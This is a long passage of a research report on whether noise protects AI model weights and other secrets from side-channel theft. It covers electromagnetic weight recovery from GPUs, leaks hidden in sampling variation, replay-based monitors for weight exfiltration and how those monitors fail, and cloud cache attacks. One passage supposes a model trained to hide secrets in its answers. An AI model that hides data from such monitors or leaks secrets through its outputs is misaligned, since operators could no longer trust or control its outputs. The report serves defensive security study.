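Much of the noise in these experiments came from the chip itself. A GPU runs many small sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time, and their emissions overlap. The threads also don't start at exactly the same moment in every run, which makes the recordings harder to line up. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), adds that varying input sizes, mixed number formats and automatic software optimizations make traces of AI work less predictable than most.

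This noise is an unplanned defense, because chip designers run threads in parallel for speed. A small test in the BarraCUDA experiments suggests that handling many requests together does not make a chip much safer than handling them singly. When the Orin Nano processed 16 inputs together instead of one, the number of threads rose about 14-fold, but the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

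Horvath and colleagues attribute the small difference to the chip's size. It can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the additional threads had to wait, and the computation took longer without its emissions becoming much more blurred. A large data-center chip has many more processing blocks running in parallel. They think their method would extend to such chips but would take more effort as the number of blocks rises, since a probe placed over one block may not pick up the others.

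A second limit on this defense is that neural networks can apply the same weight to several inputs at once. Suppose a chip multiplies one weight by three different inputs at the same moment. To an observer who tracks only the first product, the other two are noise. But all three depend on the weight, so an observer who knows the inputs can use part of that noise as signal by testing a guess about the weight against all three products together.

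*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialized units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. These units do more work in parallel than the general-purpose ones that BarraCUDA targeted, so any single thread's emissions are harder to pick out. By accounting for a whole group of threads that used the same weight, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces needed, 100,000 and 300,000. One weight took only about 10,000 traces when the researchers also combined several moments at which the chip used it.

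*Kraken* contrasts its figure of 10,000 traces with the millions that BarraCUDA required. The gap is smaller on the Orin Nano, where BarraCUDA had already averaged about 300,000. Still, the newer attack worked against busier units running at a higher speed, and it needed far fewer traces than any attack in the earlier study. The protection from noise shrank because the researchers had a better description of how the board uses power, not because the board had become quieter, and an owner could not have noticed any change.

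A language model reuses its weights even more, because each weight in a layer typically acts on every token of the input, and a server that handles many requests at once applies the same weight to all of them. Whether this helps a thief depends on which inputs the thief knows. Both groups of experiments assume an observer who knows the inputs, but an outsider listening to a public AI service would know at most their own prompts. Other users' prompts would remain noise to that outsider, though perhaps not to an insider who can read the request logs.

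BarraCUDA needed only known inputs to recover the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano. Kraken's close-range result required inputs that the researchers could choose, so that they could isolate one weight at a time. Kraken states that this approach won't work against language models, because these models first convert each token into a fixed list of numbers that an outsider cannot set freely. Recovering weights would then require reading finer details inside the Tensor Cores, whose exact order of operations the researchers did not know.

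### From a meter away

A probe on an open circuit board is a poor model of a spy outside a building, so Kraken also reports recordings made with an antenna 100 centimeters from the chip, behind glass. The chip was in an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.

The researchers tried to identify one weight in each of three blocks of the model, assuming they already knew the seven weights next to it. Each unknown weight had 5,106 plausible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one block, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A correct value would reach the top twelve by luck about once in 425 tries, so the emissions almost certainly carried some information about the weights.

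This still falls far short of copying the weights. A real thief would not start out knowing seven neighboring weights, and could not tell that the fifth or twelfth candidate was the right one. If the thief used each recovered weight to find the next, any errors would carry forward. At 25 centimeters without the glass, half as many traces gave better results. Coarser information was much easier to read, and the emissions clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated.

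Kraken describes exploiting the far-field leakage as "not yet practical" and says that metal shielding would solve the problem. Most servers already sit in metal cases, but manufacturers do not generally design those cases to prevent eavesdropping, and Xiao and colleagues read architectures from outside a desktop computer's case. How much an ordinary server case and rack would weaken the weight-related signal remains to be measured.

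The researchers also point out that a thief might not need every weight. Many developers adapt an open model by training only a small set of additional weights. The rest are public, so a thief needs to recover only the additional ones. An AI company that trained its own model from scratch is less exposed, because a thief would have to recover all of the weights.

The table compares the conditions of the main tests.

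| Device | Position of the sensor | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, data-center chip | On the power cable | 930 in total, five seconds each | Type of work, 97% accuracy |
| Five consumer cards | Up to 6 meters away | 141,000 runs in total | Architecture, but no weights |
| Jetson Nano, small board | Against the opened board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
| Orin Nano, general-purpose units | Against the opened board | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters |
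| Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | Against the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288 weights |
| RTX 4090, consumer card | 100 centimeters away, through glass | 2 million | Three weights ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 |

The H200 is the only data-center chip in the table, and in that experiment the researchers were trying to learn one of three answers. All the recovered weights come from small boards with a probe held against them.

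### One card and a full hall

None of these devices was surrounded by thousands of others. Measurements taken inside a working AI hall would help show how much it adds to the noise, but a search found no published measurements of the electromagnetic background in one. Operators may have taken their own without publishing them.

The closest published work either measures individual pieces of equipment or calculates the total emissions. *Analysis on Extraction of Potential Radiated Emission Limit Line* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses emission data from 155 data-center devices to estimate a possible future legal limit. *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks* (Sun and colleagues, 2021) predicts a whole site's emissions from measurements of a single rack, because a full simulation of so many racks would be too large to run. *The Hidden RF Crisis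 In AI Data Centres*, an article in the trade magazine Electronics For You, describes the noise floor in these buildings as "exceptionally high and climbing". This is consistent with packing more power into less space, but the formulas require a numerical value rather than a description.

Engineers estimate a site's total emissions to prevent interference with radio services and other equipment. The unplanned defense depends instead on how strong one card's leak is compared with everything else that reaches the same spot, so even a good estimate of the total would not be enough to assess it.

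As a rough calculation, suppose that a listener outside the building is trying to read one of 1,000 identical cards, all about equally far away and doing unrelated work. If the target card's own activity was the main source of noise when it stood alone, the noise power is now 1,000 times higher, and averaging it away takes 1,000 times as many traces. Kraken's 2 million traces would become 2 billion. Collecting them would take about 1,000 days at the pace of the BarraCUDA recordings, which produced up to 20 million traces in ten days. If the listener's own receiver was the main source of noise in the original test, the other cards would make less difference, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

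By this reasoning, consolidation should add to the electromagnetic noise around any one chip, because it puts more equipment into the same space. But the calculation assumes that emissions from neighboring equipment are random and unrelated to the target's, which may not be true in a dedicated cluster. Peng and colleagues treat the emissions of data-center equipment as narrowband, meaning each is concentrated around a particular frequency. A listener can often filter out steady noise of that kind.

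Nearby cards may also be doing nearly the same thing at the same time. In a large training run, they go through the same cycle, and in some arrangements they apply copies of the same weights to different data, whereas in a mixed facility the next card might be rendering a film. Parallel threads inside a single chip are similar, and their activity turned out to be partly signal. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is also true of separate cards. Small differences in timing might blur the pattern completely, since the Kraken researchers had trouble aligning recordings of even one card.

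Other features of large clusters are likely to hinder a listener. Companies often split a large model across many cards, which Xiao and colleagues recognize as a difficulty for their method and leave to future work. The tests of whether any weight-related signal reached the antenna filled each batch with copies of one input, whereas a public service combines requests from different people. The weight-recovery experiments all targeted finished models with fixed weights. During training, the weights change at every update, which leaves little time to average measurements of any one set of values.

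Noise from surrounding equipment gives much less protection against an attacker who can touch the hardware. The fields closest to a chip fade quickly with distance, so a probe held against one card picks up relatively little from the next. The attacker's remaining obstacles are mostly practical. The Kraken paper notes that placing a probe over a powerful card means removing its cooling, which risks overheating the card and shutting it down. In a well-monitored cluster, the server's temperature readings would probably reveal the attempt before the attacker had collected the first million traces.

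An operator could measure the effect of the hall fairly directly by recording one card in its normal rack, first with the neighboring machines switched off and then with them running their usual jobs, and comparing how well the same signal stands out in each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their H200 traces, which would provide a baseline from a card measured on its own.

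## Experiments on chance variation in model outputs as cover for a leak

The electromagnetic noise around a chip mainly hinders outsiders. A language model's answers also vary slightly by chance because of rounding in the chip's arithmetic, and this variation can help a thief who already controls the server.

### Why the same prompt can produce different words

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses random numbers to pick one, favoring those with high scores. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the answer should in principle be the same every time.

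In practice it often isn't, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up far more numbers, and a tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may change.

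The order of the additions depends largely on how many other requests the service is handling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) says a prompt is often "silently batched with other users' prompts", and the chip divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, two parts of the chip may each add two of the numbers and then combine the results, but when the batch holds four requests, one part may add all four numbers in sequence.

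In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this changing load is the main reason AI services give inconsistent answers. It also observed that services running on ordinary processors, not just GPUs, have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). In one of the company's tests, cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three different loads. The wording changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33.

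Much of this ambient noise comes from other people's activity, so a working service may have more of it than a laboratory does. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times, and the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have. When they repeated the test on their own machine with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the answers split at only 0.2%. The two tests used different models and little more than a single prompt, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the busier environment.

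### Replaying answers on a trusted server

A thief who takes over a server could hide data in choices that look like this harmless variation, and an accomplice could collect it by using the service like any other customer. The operator cannot close this channel, because the server has to answer its users. The square root law doesn't limit it either, since the server is already allowed to send data.

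The operator does have one large advantage, which is that it owns the model and can work out what the server should have written. Rinberg and colleagues built a defense on this:

1. The operator fixes the seed for each request and keeps a secure log of the prompt, the seed and the answer.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logged answers, which the thief cannot predict.
3. The trusted server runs each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, and calculates which token the seed should have produced at every position.
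4. It compares those tokens with the ones that users received.
5. If the differences exceed what harmless variation normally produces, security staff investigate.

In the third step, the trusted server calculates each next token from the text the user received, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the check. This also lets the server check a whole answer in a single pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient as generating it. The server can check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

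An honest server's output will still differ from the replay in places because of harmless numerical variation. But the check leaves a dishonest server very little freedom. If only one token would pass at some position, the server's choice there conveys nothing. Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that would pass at each position and used the counts to calculate the most information a hidden message could carry, whatever method the thief used.

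The experiments covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 real user prompts. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the extractable information to less than 0.5%, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, a service that sends out a terabyte a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check and in over 200 days with it. The one-day figure holds only if the thief replaces all outgoing text with stolen data, which even a crude filter would notice. A careful thief would already be slower, so the check may slow such a thief by a factor of less than 200.

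The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract has "< 10⁻²" (1%), while the body has 10⁻²% (0.01%). The graphs plot the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably right and the abstract seems to be missing a percent sign. In 500-token answers, a 1% rate would produce five false alarms per answer, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in every 20 answers. Even the lower rate covers only tokens the system rates as "dangerous". Up to another 0.5% could fall into a milder "suspicious" class.

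For the result to hold, the operator must also keep accurate logs, prevent the thief from influencing the seeds, block leaks through side channels such as the timing of replies, and keep the thief from controlling the trusted server. The trusted server is easier to protect than the main one because it needs to send out little more than its verdicts and can be almost cut off from the network. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that a determined attacker could reduce the slowdown from 200 times to about 100.

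### Telling harmless differences from suspicious ones

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the served token scored below the one the trusted server would have picked with the same random numbers. Only counting mismatches would treat a near-tie and a bizarre choice alike. Rounding can easily swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, but it rarely lifts a token past one with a much higher score. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

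The researchers tested this measure on faulty servers rather than on leaks. One server ran a compressed copy of the model with only 4 bits per weight, another used the wrong seed, and a third chose tokens slightly more randomly than it should have. The measure identified the compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler faults typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a faulty server often produced the expected token more than 95% of the time. A thief could alter tokens more selectively than a fault does, so these figures are only a rough guide to how quickly the method would find a leak.

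A bug in Anthropic's service, described by Karvonen and colleagues, suggests what can go unnoticed without a replay. The bug often kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went undetected for weeks, even though some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. A replay system would probably have caught it much sooner, but many of the system's genuine alarms would also turn out to be bugs rather than leaks.

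Differences in hardware can make it much harder to tell an honest server from a faulty one. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia's H200 chips. When H200s had also written the answers, only one token in 1,000 trailed the expected one by more than 0.01 points on the model's scoring scale. When older A100 chips had written them, that threshold was 4.02 points. For the compressed model running on H200s, it was 3.07, so by this measure an honest server with different chips looked worse than a faulty one with the same chips. The averages still distinguished the two, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the type of chip made no difference.

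When both types of chip counted as normal for the Qwen model, the standard score could not detect the slightly too random server, even with 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. Standardizing hardware and software therefore removes some of the cover, at least for some models.

Software settings also affect outputs. The researchers checked five companies that offered the same Llama model to the public, and three diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. An outside customer might mistake that difference for something worse, but an operator checking its own servers would know which template they use.

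### Adding up weak evidence

Even a low rate of benign mismatches affects a large share of responses, because each response contains hundreds of tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that benign mismatches affected between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens across four open models, but that between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless, because leaks are rare and most of the alarms would be false.

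Their monitor keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1 and rises when responses contain large mismatches more often than honest traffic does. Responses without such mismatches can bring it down. One odd response has little effect, but a steady excess multiplies the score until it reaches 200 and sets off the alarm. The researchers proved that the chance of the monitor ever raising a false alarm is below 1%. The proof assumes that the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the operator measured the normal rate, and that the server was honest during that measurement.

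They then simulated two thieves. The first didn't know the seed, and the monitor caught this thief in all 1,000 trial runs on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. None of the honest runs set off the monitor.

For comparison, the researchers applied the earlier token-by-token classification from Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. On every model, this alarm went off within 250 responses in at least 98% of the honest runs, and it never caught the first thief. This was a harsh way to use the system, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how an operator should combine the ratings of many tokens. But even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about five alarms in the roughly 52,000 tokens of the smallest model's 250 honest responses, so a single-token alarm looks hopeless. The later study builds on the two earlier ones, and all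 three share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic.

The second thief knew the seed and so could stay closer to the pattern of harmless variation. The monitor caught this thief much more often with some models than with others.

| Model | Tokens with a benign mismatch | Responses with at least one | Highest leak rate tested with the seed known | Runs in which the monitor caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
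| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |

The monitor failed on the two noisiest models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, and a small rounding difference might change which parts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues regard this explanation as a guess, since the four models differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the 32-billion-parameter model was much quieter than the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers treat the noise as a property of the model and its serving system together, so an operator has to measure the normal noise level of its own system rather than use a figure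 from someone else's experiment.

These tests may also overstate how well the monitor works. The servers handled one request at a time, so other users' requests added no noise. If Thinking Machines Lab is right that such requests are the main source of noise in a working service, a real operator could see more benign mismatches, and a thief would have more cover. The 1,000 honest runs for each model also reshuffled the same 250 responses, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent runs.

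The undetected leaks, like other slow ones, threaten small secrets much more than model weights. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 responses of the length used in the test. The monitor checked 250 responses from that model and detected nothing. Leaking the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example would take about 18 trillion tokens. A service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would need six months to leak them, even if the thief controlled every server.

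### Making the answers repeatable

If the noise comes from the changing order of arithmetic, the operator could fix the order, which engineers call deterministic inference. A trusted server with the same setup would then reproduce every answer exactly, so a single mismatch would show that something was wrong.

The obstacle to deterministic inference has been speed. Thinking Machines Lab's method of September 2025 produced 1,000 identical answers in 1,000 runs, but according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) it reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a popular program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower method and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies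 have mostly kept deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable shrank quickly during 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that existing methods could cut throughput by up to 74%. Their own method keeps the normal fast routines and pads every batch to the same size while the model is writing. In one of their tests, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the older approach and 32.6 with theirs. In November, Xin and colleagues came closer to normal speed by fixing only the few settings that usually change with the batch. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than a normal one, whereas the deterministic modes built into existing software took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

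In those speed tests, the server always chose the highest-scoring token. Xin and colleagues also tested random sampling from a known seed, which matters more for catching leaks. On each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, all 512 answers were identical when they reran them in different batches, and the scores matched when they checked the finished text. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than normal, which an operator worried about theft could plausibly accept.

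On a deterministic server, a thief could no longer use numerical noise to hide a leak in the choice of words, provided that the seeds and logs are trustworthy. This follows from how the check works, but none of the leak experiments used such a server. A thief could still try to leak data through the timing of replies.

Repeatability is also fragile. *Vosti* (2026) points out that it has to hold across the whole serving system, because repeatable arithmetic doesn't help if the scheduler gives it different inputs. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical answers only within one deployment, with the same hardware, software and settings. They also found that processing could take more than four times as long when settings tuned for one kind of traffic were used on another, so operators will want to change the settings. They would have to make each change on the trusted server too, and a company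 that uses several types of chip would need a matching trusted server for each.

This conflicts with another part of the defense. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the trusted server could run a version of the software from before the thief got in, or a separately built system. Neither is likely to reproduce every answer exactly. An operator may therefore have to choose between a very sensitive check that runs the same software as the suspected server and a more independent one that has to tolerate some noise.

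Moving a model into a dedicated cluster with one type of chip would make standardization easier. But that alone wouldn't remove this noise, because the size of each batch would still depend on how many people were using the model at that moment.

### Leaks that match the replay

All the leak experiments used open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one decides which to keep. Rinberg and colleagues expect that some versions of it would allow more tokens to pass the check, leaving more room for a leak.

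Even with no noise, replay could show that the server changed the model's answer, but not that the answer was harmless. Rinberg and colleagues state that their defense doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior. If training had led a model to put secrets in its answers, the trusted copy would write the same answers and every token would match. A model without access to its own weights might have only smaller secrets to reveal, such as a password in its instructions. Replay would also miss a competitor training a new model on an existing model's answers, since those answers are genuine. To stop these leaks, an operator has to check what the answers contain or limit how much output any one customer can collect.

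## Measurements of shared hardware in working clouds

Requests from other users can change the words a model produces, and programs sharing a computer can also affect how long its work takes. Another customer on the same machine can measure those delays without controlling the server or seeing its output. Several groups have tested such measurements on cloud servers that anyone can rent, where noise from heavy use had for years seemed to make the measurements useless.

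### How neighbors slow each other down

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers even though several may run on one physical server. The server's software stops tenants from reading one another's data, but they still compete for the same processors, memory, disks and network links. *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments* (2026) found that tenants whose work depended on the disk lost about 66% of their performance when a neighbor overloaded the disk, and 35% to 37% when a neighbor overloaded the processor, memory or network.

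Much smaller delays can reveal secrets. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Each core, or processing unit, has its own caches, and all the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache, which is divided into tens of thousands of compartments called sets. When one tenant's program loads data into a set, it may push out another tenant's data, so the other tenant's next read of that data takes slightly longer. A program can therefore time its own reads to detect that another program has just used a particular set. If a neighbor's encryption program uses a set only when a bit of its key is 1, the pattern of delays can reveal the key.

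A spy timing delays on a shared server can't tell from a delay alone which tenant caused it, and when many tenants are busy, most delays come from tenants other than the victim. The victim also does nothing to make the signal easier to detect, unlike the sender in Lampson's covert channel.

### Early tests on Amazon's servers

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, studied EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. For a few dollars, they had a 40% chance of placing their own virtual machine on the same physical server as a chosen target. From there, they could estimate a neighboring website's traffic. They also timed a neighbor's keystrokes, which can help an attacker guess a password, but they did this only on their own test machine with nothing else running.

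The researchers did not steal any encryption keys. The hardware allowed it in principle, but they explained that it was harder in practice, partly because of the unknown load from other customers and a "fortuitous" choice of processor configuration. As far as they could tell, EC2 had two unplanned defenses. They did not assume that the noise from other customers would last around the clock, because EC2's machines might well be idle some of the time, especially outside peak hours, and a patient attacker could wait for those periods.

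Amazon responded in a September 2009 security bulletin, which a Purdue University document reproduces. Amazon acknowledged that the research could help an attacker get onto the same server as a target. But according to Microsoft's *New Type of Cloud Computing Vulnerability?*, Amazon maintained that the techniques would not work in practice.

### The noise on Google Cloud Run

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues measured this unplanned defense directly in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024). They used Cloud Run, a Google service that runs customers' programs on demand, often for only a few minutes. Background activity there touched a typical cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet machine in their laboratory, where the rate was 0.29 times per millisecond.

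The researchers then tested four existing methods for a preparatory step, in which the spy works out how to watch a given set. They ran each method more than 88,000 times on Cloud Run, over five days and at four times of day.

| Existing method | Success on the quiet machine | Success on Cloud Run | Success on Cloud Run, 3 to 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most noise-tolerant | 98.8% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
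| Next | 97.0% | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| Next | 98.2% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| Least noise-tolerant | 98.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

Scores on the quiet laboratory machine barely predicted which methods would work amid the noise on Cloud Run. The method with the lowest laboratory score came second on Cloud Run, and one that scored 98.5% in the laboratory nearly always failed on Cloud Run.

Noise protected the victims largely by slowing the spy down. A spy that doesn't know where to look may have to prepare for all 57,344 cache sets on a typical Cloud Run server, which would have taken about 14.6 hours with the best of the four methods. At the speed measured on the quiet machine, it would take only about 20 minutes. Cloud Run stops a program after an hour at most, and some competing services stop it after 10 to 15 minutes. So the noise protected customers in combination with the time limit, which Google presumably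 set for other reasons.

Zhao and colleagues then developed better methods that did all this preparation in 2.4 minutes on average, with a median success rate of 99.1%. The servers were as noisy as before, so the protection shrank only because the methods had improved, as with the small GPU boards.

For the full attack, the victim was a program that signs messages to prove who sent them. It picks a new secret number for each signature, and anyone who learns enough bits of these numbers over several signatures can work out the signing key. The researchers ran 52 pairs of spy and victim programs on Cloud Run and picked up a signal from 47 of the victims. They recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits from those 47, and an average of 68%. About 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the spy was on the victim's server, the attack took 19 seconds on average.

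The researchers set up the victims themselves. The victims ran an outdated version of the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that had a known weakness, and the spy could make them sign messages on request. Up-to-date encryption software should be much harder to attack in this way. The experiment tested whether the noise would protect vulnerable software from a spy, and the noise did not.

### Why the nights were no quieter

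The table's figures for 3 to 5 a.m. are hardly better for the spy than the whole-day average. Ristenpart and colleagues had expected idle machines at such hours, though they were writing in 2009 about a different company's cloud. Zhao and colleagues guess that when demand falls, the provider packs the remaining work onto fewer servers and turns the others off or leaves them empty, so the servers still in use stay about as busy as before.

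Engineers call this server consolidation, but its effect is nearly the opposite of moving AI work into a dedicated cluster, because it puts more unrelated customers on each machine. If the guess is right, the night-time noise is a by-product of saving money, and a provider that kept more servers running overnight, perhaps to respond faster to sudden demand, would unintentionally reduce the noise on each one.

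### What the cloud companies rely on

According to Zhao and colleagues, cloud companies believed that attacks through the last-level cache were no threat outside the laboratory. As an example, they cite the 2022 edition of a security paper by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which dismissed such attacks as impractical. In a later edition (AWS, 2024), the section on the subject, *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, does not use the word "impractical". AWS explains there that two customers never use the same core at the same time, so they don't share its private caches. Some sizes of virtual machine can still share parts of the last-level cache, though not simultaneously. Customers who don't want to share a server can reserve one.

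These rules are planned defenses and don't depend on how busy neighboring virtual machines are. A later field study suggests why that matters. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues attacked their own virtual machines on Google's and Amazon's production servers, using a processor flaw from 2018 that the industry thought it had contained. On Google's servers, they stole a web server's private key in 25 of 28 attempts, taking 14.2 hours on average.

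Those servers were mostly idle, so the researchers added three virtual machines to load the cache, disk and network, and sent the victim 100 web requests per second. All ten attempts under these conditions succeeded, after 15.2 hours on average. The times varied too much for ten attempts to reveal a slowdown of an hour or two. But the noise also made no significant difference to how often the researchers misread a byte.

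The noise probably mattered so little partly because the web server's key stayed in memory, so the attacker could read it repeatedly and average out the errors. The numbers in the Cloud Run experiment were harder to get because each was used for only one signature. A finished model's weights are more like the web server's key, since they also stay the same from one read to the next.

Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers, paid the researchers more than $150,000 and added a defense. On Amazon's servers the same attack reached only data that wasn't sensitive, because AWS keeps customers' memory out of reach of the software that manages the virtual machines. AWS told customers that their data was not at risk. Both companies reported that their monitoring had not detected any of the attacks, although the researchers had been at work for several months and had told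 them which machines to expect the attacks on.

The internet company Cloudflare had relied more heavily on leaks being slow. Its Workers service runs programs from thousands of customers inside a single process, the basic unit that an operating system keeps separate from others. An earlier attack had leaked 120 bits an hour, and Cloudflare's detection system depended on attacks being too slow to take anything valuable before it reacted. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, describes an attack that leaked up to 12 bits a second on the live service. The researchers used it to take a login token from a program of their own. Cloudflare then strengthened the detection system and the barriers between customers, and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness.

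### Leaks between GPUs

Cloud companies often give each customer whole GPUs. This prevents leaks inside a chip, but the chips in one server still share the connections and memory around them.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found a leak between two virtual machines on Google's cloud that used different GPUs. One virtual machine was drawing three-dimensional cartoon characters, and the other could identify which of 50 characters it was drawing with an accuracy score of about 88%, compared with about 2% for guessing. However, the researchers had rented one machine with four GPUs and divided it in two themselves. The result shows that the hardware leaks, but not that Google puts two customers on one machine in this way. No other customer's work was running on the machine that could have hidden the signal.

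A language model can leak information in a similar way. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a model on one GPU and a spy program on another in the same server. The model kept part of its data in the server's main memory, which both GPUs used. When the spy program could separate one request from the next, its estimates of answer length had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths. With the three larger models, it separated the requests in six of nine attempts.

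In this experiment, other activity on the server helped the spy, although such activity can also hide a signal. The method failed on an otherwise idle server because the model's effect on memory was too small to measure unless something else was also using the memory. An idle server would not necessarily be safe, since the spy could create the extra load, but the operator might notice the resources this used.

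Song and colleagues tested a widely used production system for serving language models in four configurations, including one that handled 48 requests at once. In each, the spy did no better than chance at telling whether the model was working. They think this is because the system writes to main memory in short bursts and at a low average rate. Engineers designed the system for speed, so this protection also appears to be accidental. In a separate test, the model wrote two answers at a time, and because the requests overlapped, the spy could make out only two periods of activity in a series of 60 requests.

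The protection neighbors give depends on the side channel. *MoEcho* (2025) tested four that reveal what users ask a language model. Neighbors' activity did not affect the one based on the GPU's performance counters, or the one based on a core's private caches as long as the neighbors ran on other cores. It could degrade the other two, but the interference soon stopped growing because the hardware ran at most three processes at once.

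### Small keys and large models

The attacks in these studies targeted encryption programs, a web server, a login token and graphics software, and those on language models revealed information about users' requests and the answers. None of the attacks was an attempt to steal model weights. The results show that noise in a working cloud does not reliably protect a small secret, but model weights are still protected by their size.

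The table applies the rates the researchers measured to an encryption key and to the 70-billion-parameter model from MIRI's example. It assumes no errors and excludes the time needed to find the secret.

| Leak | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2, cooperating sender (Ristenpart and colleagues) | 0.2 | 21 minutes | 89,000 years |
| Google's cloud (Hertogh and colleagues) | About 8 | 32 seconds | 2,200 years |
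| Cloudflare Workers (Schwarzl and colleagues) | 12 | 21 seconds | 1,500 years |
| GPUs sharing main memory, cooperating sender (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 890 years |
| Directly linked GPUs, cooperating sender (Zhang and colleagues) | 70,590 | Under 0.01 seconds | 92 days |

Only the last of these leaks is fast enough to threaten the weights themselves. It is a covert channel, so the sending program would already need access to the weights. About 5% of the bits arrived wrong, and the receiving program, which ran on a GPU in the same system, would still have to get the data out of the building. For most attackers, a key or password would be a much better target because it might give them an easier way to get the weights.

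### Removing the noise and the neighbor together

Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof solution was to let customers insist on servers that run nobody else's programs. They calculated that this need never waste more than one server's capacity, which is trivial for a large customer. An AI company with a dedicated cluster has the same arrangement on a much larger scale.

Such a cluster removes the noise of other tenants along with any spies among them. In the Cloud Run measurements, noise cut the success rate of the least noise-tolerant old method in the preparatory step from 98.5% to 3.2%, a factor of about 30. By this rough estimate, a company that gave up that noise would have to reduce the number of hostile programs on its servers at least thirtyfold to be safer against that method. The newer methods succeeded 99% of the time on the same busy servers, so noise provides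 very little protection against them, and almost any reduction in hostile programs would justify giving it up.

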